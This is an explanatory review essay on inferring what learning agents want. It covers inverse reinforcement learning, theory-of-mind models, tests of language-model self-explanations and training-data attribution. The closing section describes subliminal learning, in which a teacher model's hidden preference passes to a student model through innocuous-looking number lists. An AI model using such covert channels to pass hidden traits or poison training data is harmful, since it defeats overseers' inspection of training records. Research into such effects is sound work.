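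If the observer doesn't know the step size, the first step shows only that the step size times the difference is 0.4. The difference could be 0.4 with a step size of 1, or 4 with a step size of 0.1. When there are several weights, the observer can recover their signs and ratios, which give their direction, but not their overall size. The same is true of the learners of Guo and colleagues if the observer doesn't know the constant in the threshold. The observer can then tell that one option is twice as bad as another, but not how bad either is. This is enough to predict which option the learner will come to prefer, but not whether it would give up A for a payment of 1.

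### When the observer has the wrong learning rule

For the same two-option learner, the rule of Jacq and colleagues gives a difference of τ × ln(0.525 ÷ 0.475), or 0.1τ. With τ equal to 1, this is 0.1 instead of 0.4, from the same observation. Watching for longer would expose the error, because under that rule a learner with a single choice to make reaches its final policy in one step, whereas this learner moves again, to a θ of about 0.2.

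In experiments, the methods have worked better with a wrong assumed rule than this example suggests. Jacq and colleagues gave their method the wrong value of τ and tried it on four kinds of learner in the grid world, only one of which followed the assumed rule. The observer's agent outscored three of the learners and scored slightly less than the fourth (3.65 against 3.99), a difference well within the variation between runs. Ramponi and colleagues recovered the weights of learners that used three rules other than the one their method assumes, while the older method failed on a gradient learner.

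Ramponi and colleagues also found a good reward for the hopper. But they gave their method only two features to weigh, the distance moved and the size of the robot's actions, while Jacq and colleagues used a neural network that could represent a much wider range of rewards. By choosing those two features, Ramponi and colleagues had done much of the interpretation in advance.

Many of these tests also measure only whether the inferred reward trains a good agent. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this may be enough for imitating an agent, but understanding its motives requires knowing the reward it actually pursues. They also cite experiments in which a wrong assumption about how reward leads to behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, though better assumptions reduced them.

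Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with people. An engineer can often look up an artificial agent's learning rule, but when a language-model agent learns by rewriting its notes, it is hard to see what would correspond to the gradient.

### When the observer sees only actions

So far, the observer has known θ exactly. Usually they would have to estimate it from the learner's choices, which takes far more data. In the two-option example, the probability of choosing A rises from 50% to 52.5%. With 100 choices from each policy, the standard error of the estimated change is about 7 percentage points, nearly three times the change. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would take about 20,000 choices from each policy.

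A learner may not make that many choices before it changes again. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues therefore group consecutive stretches of behaviour into bundles and treat each bundle as the work of a single policy. Larger bundles reduce the random error but mix policies that differ more. In our example, a bundle of ten successive policies would cover probabilities from 50% to 70%. They derive an upper limit on the total error, which helps the observer choose a bundle size. They assume that the learner takes small gradient steps and that the observer knows the step size.

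Ramponi and colleagues show that if the observer estimates the gradient from too little data at each stage, some of the resulting error in the weights may remain however many stages the observer watches. This error did not matter in their own experiments.

### Two models of a learner

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer with weaker assumptions about how the agent learns. The observer sees the situations and the agent's actions but not its rewards, and makes a new estimate at every step.

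They consider two models of the learner. The first is a *no-regret* learner. Regret is the reward the learner would have received by acting in the best way from the start, minus the reward it received. A learner that picks B 100 times in 10,000 choices, when B is worth 0.4 less than A, has a total regret of 40, or 0.004 per choice. For a no-regret learner, the regret per choice shrinks towards zero over time. The model doesn't specify how the learner achieves this.

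The other model is a *Boltzmann* learner, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its estimate of the action's reward). Its estimates approach the true rewards as it learns. The number β measures how consistently it picks the better option. Unlike a no-regret learner, it keeps choosing worse options at a steady rate even after it has learned the true rewards.

The table shows whether the observer's average error is certain to shrink towards zero. The answers are the same for a single repeated choice and for tasks with many states, where the observer estimates the long-term value of each action instead of its reward.

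| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The probabilities with which a Boltzmann agent would choose each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Guaranteed |

A learner that always picks A is enough to prove the impossibility. It has no regret if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, or if both are worth ½. Any estimate of the two values will be far off in at least one of these cases, and watching for longer doesn't help because the behaviour never changes.

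This learner makes no mistakes, so the proof relies on the same ambiguity that arises with a finished agent. The learner that Guo and colleagues describe, which explores at random and then commits, shows that adding mistakes would not be enough to remove it. Some no-regret learners are still readable, though. The learner that drops options one by one also has low regret, and an observer who also knows its rule can recover its payoffs.

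An observer can find a no-regret learner's best action by copying the learner. The observer assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. The observer then makes the same choices as the learner one step later, so if the actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the learner's. In a task with many states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and the bound increases by the number of states instead of by 1. Copying identifies good actions but explains very little, because the observer never finds out what makes them good.

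For a Boltzmann learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the frequency of each action:

reward of A − reward of B ≈ (1 ÷ β) × ln(times A chosen ÷ times B chosen)

If the learner has picked A 600 times and B 400 times, the difference is about 0.41 when β is 1 and about 0.20 when β is 2. The observer therefore has to know β, just as they had to know the step size before.

The learning phase only hinders this calculation, because the formula averages in early choices that reflect the learner's mistaken estimates. The useful mistakes are the ones the agent still makes after learning, so an observer would do at least as well by watching a Boltzmann agent that has finished learning. This guarantee therefore doesn't support the idea that learning is especially revealing.

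It also applies only after the learner has tried every action at least once, and it is weaker when some actions are very rare. For example, if β is 10 and B is worth 1 less than A, a fully trained learner picks B about once in 22,000 choices.

The two conjectures in the table are less uncertain than they look, at least for a single repeated choice. If an observer's estimates of all the rewards are nearly right, the action with the highest estimated reward must be nearly the best, and the choice probabilities must be nearly right too. It is still unknown whether the errors can be as small as Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, even when some actions are very rare. They also leave open whether their results hold when rewards are random.

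An observer of a no-regret learner can also accept more than one possible answer about what the learner values. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) does this for advertisers in a repeated game by looking for every value that would make an advertiser's regret small.

### Paying the learner

An observer who can change the learner's rewards can do much more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that an observer who can pay agents for their actions can recover the differences between their rewards to any precision, whatever no-regret algorithm the agents use.

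Raising the payment for B until the learner switches from A is an unreliable way to measure how much more it values A. A switch at 0.4 would suggest that A is worth 0.4 more, but a no-regret learner responds to its whole history of payments as well as the current one. If the payment for B has been high for a long time, the learner may go on choosing B after the payments stop, and the observer would mistake an effect of that history for a preference.

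Zhang and colleagues instead have the observer play a game against the learner. The observer keeps adjusting the payments to minimize the learner's total reward, while the learner tries to maximize it. Over many rounds, the average payments cancel the differences between the options, so B receives about 0.4 more than A. The observer can read the differences from these averages without knowing the learning rule. A tenfold improvement in precision takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

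### What people infer from watching a learner

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) first showed nine people videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. In a larger study, 34 people watched one simulated robot learn to clean a room and another learn to push a box of medicine across a table.

Participants in the larger study judged progress well. They noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the other robot later improved more quickly, which matched the robots' actual rewards. As training went on, they also stopped describing the robots as lacking knowledge. But Hilpert and colleagues had told them the robots' objectives and rewards in advance, so the study can't show how well people infer a robot's goals from watching it learn. It also didn't include a group who saw only the finished behaviour.

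In the frozen-lake study, one inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. The inference is understandable, because falling into a hole ends the attempt, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit will also learn to avoid holes. Its early falls and later detours look the same whether it values safety for its own sake or only as a way to reach the exit. An observer could distinguish the two by making the holes harmless, letting the agent continue learning, and seeing whether it starts to take the direct route.

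## How well do observers predict what a particular agent will do next?

An observer can often predict an agent without knowing what it wants. Suppose many copies of the learner from the two-option example each get one payoff of 1 and one of 0 from option A, in random order. About half of them will then choose B. An observer who knows only this will be right about any one copy half the time, however many copies they have watched. An observer who also knows which payoff a copy got last will be right every time. The first observer can predict how this type of agent behaves on average, but only the second can predict what an individual will do. Studies reporting that observers predict agents well don't always make clear which kind of prediction they measured.

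### A network that learns to model agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built an observer that learns to do both. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Earlier systems relied on hand-written assumptions about how agents plan. ToMnet, the system that Rabinowitz and colleagues built, learns what to expect by watching many agents in small grid worlds. It consists of three neural networks:

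- The character network turns each of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total is the agent's character vector.
- The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode and produces a second list.
- The prediction network combines both lists with the current situation. It gives the probability of each next action, and can also predict which object the agent will end up taking and where it will spend its time.

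After training, ToMnet's network weights hold what it has learned about agents in general, and the character vector holds what it has learned about the particular agent being observed.

The simplest test shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine. Each agent had five possible actions and chose among them with fixed probabilities, whatever the situation. In one population, nearly every agent had a single favourite action. In another, most agents spread their choices more widely. If an agent has taken the same action on all n occasions so far, the ideal estimate of the probability that it will do so again is

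(α + n) ÷ (5α + n)

where α is 0.01 for the first population and 3 for the second. Before seeing anything, the observer should say 20% in both cases. After one observation, the estimate jumps to 96% in the first population but rises only to 25% in the second, where even five identical observations bring it to just 40%. ToMnet came close to these ideal estimates.

An observer trained on the wrong population will predict an individual's behaviour poorly. If it was trained only on agents with a favourite action and then sees a more variable agent move left once, it will assign a 96% probability to another move left, when 25% would be a better estimate. Rabinowitz and colleagues confirmed that ToMnet's predictions were worse for agents from a population it had not trained on. Training it on a mixture of both populations largely solved the problem, because it learned to infer which kind of agent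 it was observing.

### Types and quirks

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet on 120 reinforcement-learning agents of three designs: blind agents, agents that could see nearby cells but had no memory, and agents with both sight and memory. Each agent preferred one of four objects. Each combination of design and preference had ten agents, all trained with different random seeds. They then tested ToMnet on 120 new agents trained with other seeds.

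ToMnet predicted these agents best when it used both the character vector and the current episode. But the character vector mostly encoded each agent's type. When the researchers penalised the vector for carrying unnecessary information, only four of its eight numbers stayed in use. Two represented the agent's design and the other two its favourite object.

The numbers for design also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group explored by following walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise. These agents had the same design, so the difference probably came from chance events in training. ToMnet had detected an effect of individual history from behaviour alone, although it could not identify what in the agents' training had caused it.

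### Predicting actions based on false beliefs

In the Sally-Anne test, a standard test of theory of mind for children, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child has to say where the first person will look. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version for agents that could see only two cells in each direction. An agent saw its favourite object, then had to walk to a marked cell before coming back for it. When it reached the marked cell, the objects sometimes swapped places.

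The agent was much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position if the swap happened within its view, but a swap out of view didn't change its next move. ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would still head for the old position after a swap out of view, even though ToMnet's own input covered the whole grid, including the object's new position. But it wrongly predicted that distant swaps would have some effect, so it hadn't learned exactly how far the agents could see.

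ToMnet made similar predictions even when it had never seen a swap in training. But it may have learned only that things far from an agent rarely affect its next move, which would be enough to pass the test without representing beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues later trained a version to predict what each agent believed about the objects' positions. This required the agents' own belief reports as training data, which someone observing only behaviour wouldn't have.

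### Behaviour as a program

ToMnet needs to watch many agents before it can say much about a new one. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, avoid this by using a language model that already knows a great deal about how agents behave. Their system, ROTE, shows the language model a stretch of an agent's behaviour and asks it to write 30 short Python programs that might have produced it. ROTE then weights the programs by how well they fit:

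weight of a program ∝ starting weight × probability it gives to each observed action, multiplied together

Each program names a single action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, so that one mistake doesn't rule a program out. With six actions and an ε of 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. If two programs start with equal weights, the one that gets three more steps right ends up with about 91,000 times the other's weight. ROTE replaces programs that fit very badly and predicts the next action by a weighted vote of the rest.

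Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on agents that followed ten hand-written scripts in a grid world, such as patrolling the walls or collecting blue blocks. They also tested it on people acting out the same scripts and on language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house. The table gives the results for ROTE's best version.

| Agents | Prediction | ROTE | Asking a language model directly | Guessing |
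|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Several moves ahead | 52% | 34% | 17% |
| People acting out scripts | Several moves ahead | 33% | 18% | 17% |
| Language-model agents | Next tool used | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Jha and colleagues call ROTE's predictions of human players human-level because 25 people who tried to predict the same players did about equally well overall. But both ROTE and the human predictors were usually wrong about moves several steps ahead. ROTE predicted repetitive routines better than people did, but did worse than them when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The language model that wrote ROTE's programs was small, so a stronger one might narrow this gap.

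Although ROTE starts afresh with each agent, these tests don't show how well it predicts individuals, because the agents differed mainly in their script or task. All ten players acted out all ten scripts, so a program could do well by identifying the script, without capturing anything about the player. A test of individual prediction would have to check whether a program inferred from one player predicts that player better than it predicts another player acting out the same script.

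Jha and colleagues also watched scripted agents for 20 steps in one grid, then predicted their next ten moves in a different one without revising the programs. Accuracy fell, but ROTE still did better than the other methods. A rule like "turn when you reach a wall" applies in any grid, but "turn after six steps" may fit the first grid equally well and fail in the second.

### Changing a belief and rerunning the prediction

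An observer may also want to predict what an agent would do if it believed or wanted something else. ToMnet can't easily be used for this, because its lists of numbers have no separate place for beliefs and desires. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) provide a separate place for them in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed.

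The model estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten past trips. It then compares those preferences with five recent trips to estimate which places the pedestrian believes are closed. For example, a pedestrian who often went to a café but has stopped going may think it has closed. The part of the model that predicts the destination uses only these two estimates and the route so far, so a researcher can edit either estimate and run the prediction again.

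In the hardest test, both the pedestrians and their combinations of false beliefs were new to the model. The table shows how often each method's top prediction of a pedestrian's destination was correct.

| Method | Information about the individual | Halfway along the route | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent past destination | Past trips | 14% | 14% |
| Current route only | None | 28% | 44% |
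| Same information as the full model, but no separate beliefs and desires in the final step | Past trips | 29% | 45% |
| Full model | Past trips | 38% | 56% |
| Calculation that knows how pedestrians choose routes | Past trips | 40% | 94% |

The second row is a prediction for the average pedestrian on a given route, so the ten-point gap between it and the full model at the halfway point roughly measures how much knowing the individual helps. The method in the third row had the individual's past trips but barely used them, which shows that having the data is not enough. Almost all of the benefit came from preferences. A version of the model without beliefs predicted destinations about as accurately as the full one.

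The model was about as accurate for new pedestrians as for familiar ones (36% halfway along the route in both cases, when the combinations of beliefs were familiar). The new pedestrians used the same map and chose their destinations by the same rule, which made the test easier. Doering and colleagues did not test the model in a different town.

Editing a new pedestrian's estimated preferences changed the predictions much more than editing beliefs. When the researchers replaced the preferences with an interest in only one kind of place, the predicted probability of going to such a place rose by about 33 percentage points on average. When they edited the beliefs to mark the pedestrian's actual destination as closed, its predicted probability fell by only 2.4 points, although someone who believed it was closed would never go there.

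The model was also poor at inferring beliefs. In about 76% of cases, it correctly inferred whether a pedestrian thought a given place was open. Always answering "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time, because no pedestrian thought more than five of the 24 places were closed. But that answer would have missed every false belief, whereas the model found some of them.

Doering and colleagues then made the same edits to the beliefs or preferences of the simulated pedestrians and let them choose again. The model's top prediction matched the new destination in only 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the kind of edit and the group of pedestrians. The new destination was among its top five predictions in 33% to 47% of cases, compared with 21% for five places picked at random. No observer could predict every choice, because the pedestrians choose partly at random. But editing a belief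 in a model of an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent would respond to the edit in the same way.

### Testing explanations of language models

We can also test a verbal explanation by how well it helps an observer predict the agent's behaviour. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain the actions of simulated cars. Before answering, it could use a simulator to check what would have happened if, for example, another car had not been there. A second language model then predicted the car's goal and next action from the explanation. For four of the five language models tested, access to the simulator improved predictions of the goal by 23%, while predictions of the next action were better or about the same.

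Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, apply a similar test to language models' behaviour in real conversations. Their method has four steps:

1. Give a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 answers to each.
2. Have a second model, the investigator, look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
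4. Have a judge check how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference. The names apparently misled Gemma, even though it worked through the arithmetic correctly.

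Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the actual change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out edits with changes in between, so the results describe relatively clear cases. The false claims are still plausible, because each comes from a hypothesis the investigator thought worth testing.

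As an outside observer, Claude Opus 4.8 saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, and it correctly judged 73% of the true claims about Gemma and 74% of the false ones. Giving it any of three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity did not help. The tools' outputs usually included mentions of both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. For the tool that describes internal activity in ordinary language, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only three of 479 true claims.

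The tools sometimes misled Opus. In one case, a user asked Gemma about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But the description of Gemma's internal activity referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would not change which channel Gemma looked up.

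### Untrained and trained explainers

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to judge claims about their own behaviour, using about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They then tested the models on a kind of question absent from the training data. Each model had answered a question whose prompt contained a hint, and had to say whether it would have answered differently without it. In one set of questions, the hint was the user's opinion about who had behaved badly in a personal dispute. In the other, it was a suggested answer to an exam question, such as one attributed to a Stanford professor. The hint had changed the answer in half the cases, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

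Separately, the researchers trained versions of both models to explain their behaviour in their own words. They counted an explanation as correct if it attributed the answer to the hint when the hint had changed the answer, and didn't otherwise. The accuracies below follow from the error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report.

| Explainer | Yes or no: user's opinion | Yes or no: exam hint | Own words: both sets |
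|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 87% | 65% | 51% |
| Opus 4.8, explaining Qwen3-8B | 78% | 83% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 50% | 59% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 56% | 72% | 68% |
| Opus 4.8, explaining Qwen3.5-397B | 65% | 80% | 64% |

The untrained models' judgements were close to useless, as Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that its answer would have changed and Qwen3.5-397B almost always predicted that it wouldn't. Training improved the yes-or-no judgements of both. The larger model still rarely answered yes, so it distinguished the cases better than its accuracy suggests. Training in free explanation helped only the larger model. When Opus explained an answer that agreed with the user's opinion, it always attributed the answer to that opinion, which was correct in exactly half of those cases.

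The trained models also improved on new investigations, including some based on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool, a source they had not trained on. There they judged claims about as well as Opus did. Their free-form explanations were less useful. These explanations helped other weak models judge claims better than they did from the conversation alone, but made strong models worse at it, because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong.

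Karvonen and colleagues measure how well an observer can predict a particular model, which may run as millions of separate agents. They don't test whether an observer can tell two of those agents apart by what each has stored in memory. Opus did as well as models trained on thousands of facts about the target, so much of what an observer needs to predict the model seems to be visible in the conversation or common to language models in general. The trained models did slightly better than Opus on claims where the cause of the behaviour was vague, and knowledge of the particular model may matter most there. A different model trained on the same claims predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself, so this knowledge doesn't have to come from the inside.

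### Agents that keep changing

None of these studies tested an observer on an agent that was still learning. ToMnet's agents carried nothing over from one episode to the next, Doering's pedestrians had fixed preferences, and ROTE's agents followed fixed scripts. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that an observer should keep updating its model of an agent as it gains experience. If the agent learns, the observer also needs some idea of how the agent updates.

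ToMnet's design would make this difficult. Its character vector is a sum over past episodes, so it does not depend on their order. If each try of option A were a separate episode and the observer could see the payoffs, ToMnet would give the early winner and the late winner the same character vector. It would then make the same prediction for both, although the early winner is about to choose B and the late winner A. Doering and colleagues go a little further by reading recent trips separately. A network that read all the episodes in order could in principle distinguish the two learners, but only after observing enough similar learners to infer their learning rule.

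## Can a behaviour be traced to the experiences that produced it?

An observer who knows which payoff came last can predict whether a learner will choose A or B. Someone who has already seen the choice may want to find out which payoffs caused it. The most direct way is to remove an experience from the record, retrain the agent and see what changes. This takes moments for a learner with two payoffs. A language model would need another expensive training run for every example that might matter, so researchers use data attribution to estimate the result without retraining.

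### Influence functions

Suppose a model predicts the next number in a series by taking the mean of the numbers it has seen. After 1, 2 and 9, it predicts 4. We can give each number a weight, w, which is normally 1:

prediction = (w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 2 + w₃ × 9) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Setting a weight to 0 removes that number. An influence function estimates the effect of removing a number from the effect of changing its weight very slightly. For the mean, calculus gives

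influence of a number = (number − prediction) ÷ sum of the weights

The influence of 9 is (9 − 4) ÷ 3, so the estimated drop in the prediction from removing it is about 1.67. The actual drop is 2.5, from 4 to 1.5, because the mean of the remaining values, 1 and 2, is 1.5.

| Number removed | True change in the prediction | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.67 |
| 9 | −2.5 | −1.67 |

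The estimates have the right signs and rank the numbers correctly, but each is two-thirds of the true change because the formula divides by three, although only two numbers remain after the removal. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be 99.9% of the true change for removing one number, but only 80% for removing 200 at once.

The same approach works for anything we can measure about a trained model, such as its loss on a test question, which is a measure of how badly it does:

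estimated result = original result + Σ influenceᵢ × (wᵢ − 1)

For simple statistical models, a convenient formula gives the influence of a training example on the model's behaviour. The calculation is much harder for a neural network, because changing the weight given to one example changes every later training update.

### The effect on average and the effect in one run

Training involves chance, so we can ask what an example does on average over many training runs, or what it did in the run that produced this agent. The answers can be quite different. The table covers the copies of our learner that get payoffs of 1 and 0 from option A in random order, and shows what would have happened without the payoff of 0.

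| | Final value of A | Value without the payoff of 0 | Effect of that payoff | Choice | Choice without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early winner | 0.375 | 0.75 | −0.375 | B | A |
| Late winner | 0.625 | 0.75 | −0.125 | A | A |

On average, the payoff of 0 lowers the value of A by 0.25, but that figure is wrong for both learners. The payoff explains why the early winner chose B, but it made no difference to the late winner's choice.

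Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that earlier attribution methods predict only the average effect. They divide the error of any such prediction into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results between runs

A better method can reduce only the first part. The best single prediction of A's final value is 0.5, but every learner ends up 0.125 above or below it.

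Ilyas and Engstrom remove the variance by fixing everything except the data, including the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same data always produces the same model. A method that works perfectly for individual runs could also give the average effect if its results were averaged over many runs, but the average effect isn't enough to determine what happened in one run.

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often confuse the two kinds of attribution. They note that data seen late in training has more influence, as the second payoff does in our example. A method that reshuffles the data before retraining averages out this effect of order, which may be what distinguishes one agent from another.

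### Working backwards through a training run

MAGIC starts from the finished model and works backwards through the updates that produced it. At each update, it calculates how slightly changing the weight of each example would have changed the final result, taking all later updates into account. It then adds up these effects for each example.

We can do this by hand for the early winner. Its last payoff, 0, lowered A's value from 0.75 to 0.375, an effect of −0.375. The earlier payoff of 1 had raised the value by 0.25, but the last update halved that effect to 0.125. These figures are exact for removing either payoff alone. Adding them implies that removing both would raise the value by 0.25, but it rises by only 0.125, to its starting value of 0.5. The two payoffs interact, since the payoff of 0 would have lowered the value less if the learner had not won first.

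Storing a copy of a large model after every update would take far too much space. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to agents that learn by imitation, describes how the algorithm instead saves only some of the intermediate models and reconstructs the others by repeating the training between them.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training examples, retraining the model each time and comparing its actual loss with the predicted loss. When they removed 1% of an image classifier's training data, the correlation between actual and predicted loss was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, as one would expect from the example with the mean.

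In a later test, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.91 for an image classifier and 0.995 for a small language model (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*). The language-model tests in both studies covered only fine-tuning, so they don't show that a behaviour can be traced back through a large model's entire training.

The amount of computation is one obstacle. Attributing one output takes MAGIC three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the image classifier, this meant 15 minutes on one graphics processor, much less time than the older methods need. But MAGIC has to repeat the calculation for each output, whereas the older methods need hardly any more computation with more outputs. Chen and colleagues tried to save computation by combining outputs. When they used 50 backward passes for 500 outputs, the correlations fell to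 0.34 for the classifier and 0.39 for the language model.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that a slightly larger change in an example's weight has a slightly larger effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting model, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

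### Agents that choose their own experiences

An image classifier's training data exists before training begins, whereas a reinforcement learner's choices determine much of what it experiences. Removing one experience could therefore change all the later ones.

In our example, the early winner goes on to choose B, which always gives a reward of 0.5. Suppose we delete the reward of 0 from its log and train a new copy on the rest. The copy will value A at 0.75 and B at 0.5. But a learner with these values would have chosen A at its first free choice, and the log doesn't contain the reward A would have given. To find out what would have happened, we would have to rerun the learner's environment as well as its training.

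Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, describe a method by Hu and colleagues (2025) that avoids this problem by considering one round of training at a time. In each round, the agent collects a batch of experiences using its current policy and then updates the policy. The batch doesn't change during the update, so we can compare how each experience in it affects the policy:

influence = (direction that makes an action more likely) · (direction in which the experience pushes the policy)

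Suppose a driving agent's policy has two adjustable numbers, and the direction that makes braking more likely is (2, 1). An experience that pushes the numbers by (0.1, 0) has an influence of 0.2 on braking. One that pushes them by (−0.1, 0.1) has an influence of −0.1, so it makes braking slightly less likely.

This method misses how an experience affects what the agent experiences in later rounds. It would detect that the payoff of 0 made the early winner less likely to choose A, but not that the learner then stopped gathering evidence about A. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't clearly show what would have happened without a given experience.

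They also explain single actions, whereas people often want to know about a pattern. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. Any one of these choices may be perfectly reasonable, and only the pattern needs explaining. They propose to describe a pattern with a behaviour measure, which is any function that turns a policy into a single number. For tailgating, it could be

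tailgating = average of (1 − probability of slowing down)

where the average covers a fixed set of situations in which another car is close ahead. Because the situations are fixed, the measure depends only on the policy. We can therefore calculate how it responds to a small change in the policy, and use it in place of the single action in Hu's formula. The influence scores would then show which experiences in each round made the agent more likely to tailgate.

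Rachum and colleagues built a driving simulator for tracing an agent's behaviour to the experiences that produced it, but they haven't yet tried to do so. In one training run, their agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane. After about four million steps, it began to drive faster and crash more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the extra collisions. The reward explains why this trade-off was worthwhile, but not which experiences led the agent to discover it.

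The choice of situations can also make the measure misleading. An observer might measure overtaking by how often the agent changes lanes when the next car is 20 metres ahead. An agent that waits until the gap is 10 metres would then appear not to overtake.

### Does a finished model need a history?

Biderman and colleagues, who include Naomi Saphra, also object to studying only finished models. They point out that developers usually respond to an unwanted behaviour by training the model further rather than finding out how the behaviour arose. They think it is useful to explain why a model gave a certain answer, but the explanation may apply only to that model. An account of how training produces a behaviour could apply to every model trained in the same way, and might help developers prevent it.

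Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to only one class of image, such as dogs. Researchers found that these neurons made networks perform worse, although they had seemed a promising way to understand how a network recognises things. A later study explained why by showing that the neurons were left over from early training. Someone who looked only at the finished network might reasonably have thought they were an important part of how it worked.

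Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment on grammar. Language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure during training, and their grammar improves soon afterwards. The researchers changed when the representation developed to test whether it leads to the improvement, and the results confirmed that it does.

One could reply that an observer who knows the agent's current state can predict what it will do next without knowing its history. Biderman and colleagues themselves begin with a thrown tennis ball, whose flight we can predict from its current motion and the laws of physics without knowing who threw it. By the same reasoning, an observer can test whether a neuron matters by switching it off, without knowing how it developed.

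This reply seems right about prediction, but it leaves open how the behaviour developed. It also doesn't help someone who wants to predict how a model will behave before it exists. For example, Biderman and colleagues report that, for predicting which passages the final model will memorise, a partly trained version is a better guide than a smaller, fully trained model.

### A preference hidden in numbers

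If the developmental question requires the record of an agent's training, we might hope that a complete and readable record would answer it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a striking counterexample, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment:

1. The researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as owls.
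2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571 and so on.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student is a fresh copy of the same model and never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

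The student often names the teacher's favourite. Someone who read its entire training record would find only lists of numbers.

How strongly a student model picks up its teacher's preference depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, but 87% of the time when they trained only a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to the weights. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. They suspect that a preference for cats is a simple way for the student to fit the teacher's numbers, and that small adapters and large amounts of data both favour simple solutions.

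Repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect as adding new ones. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of subliminal learning usually use tens of thousands of examples. Any single list is therefore unlikely to be responsible for the student's preference, and removing one would probably change almost nothing.

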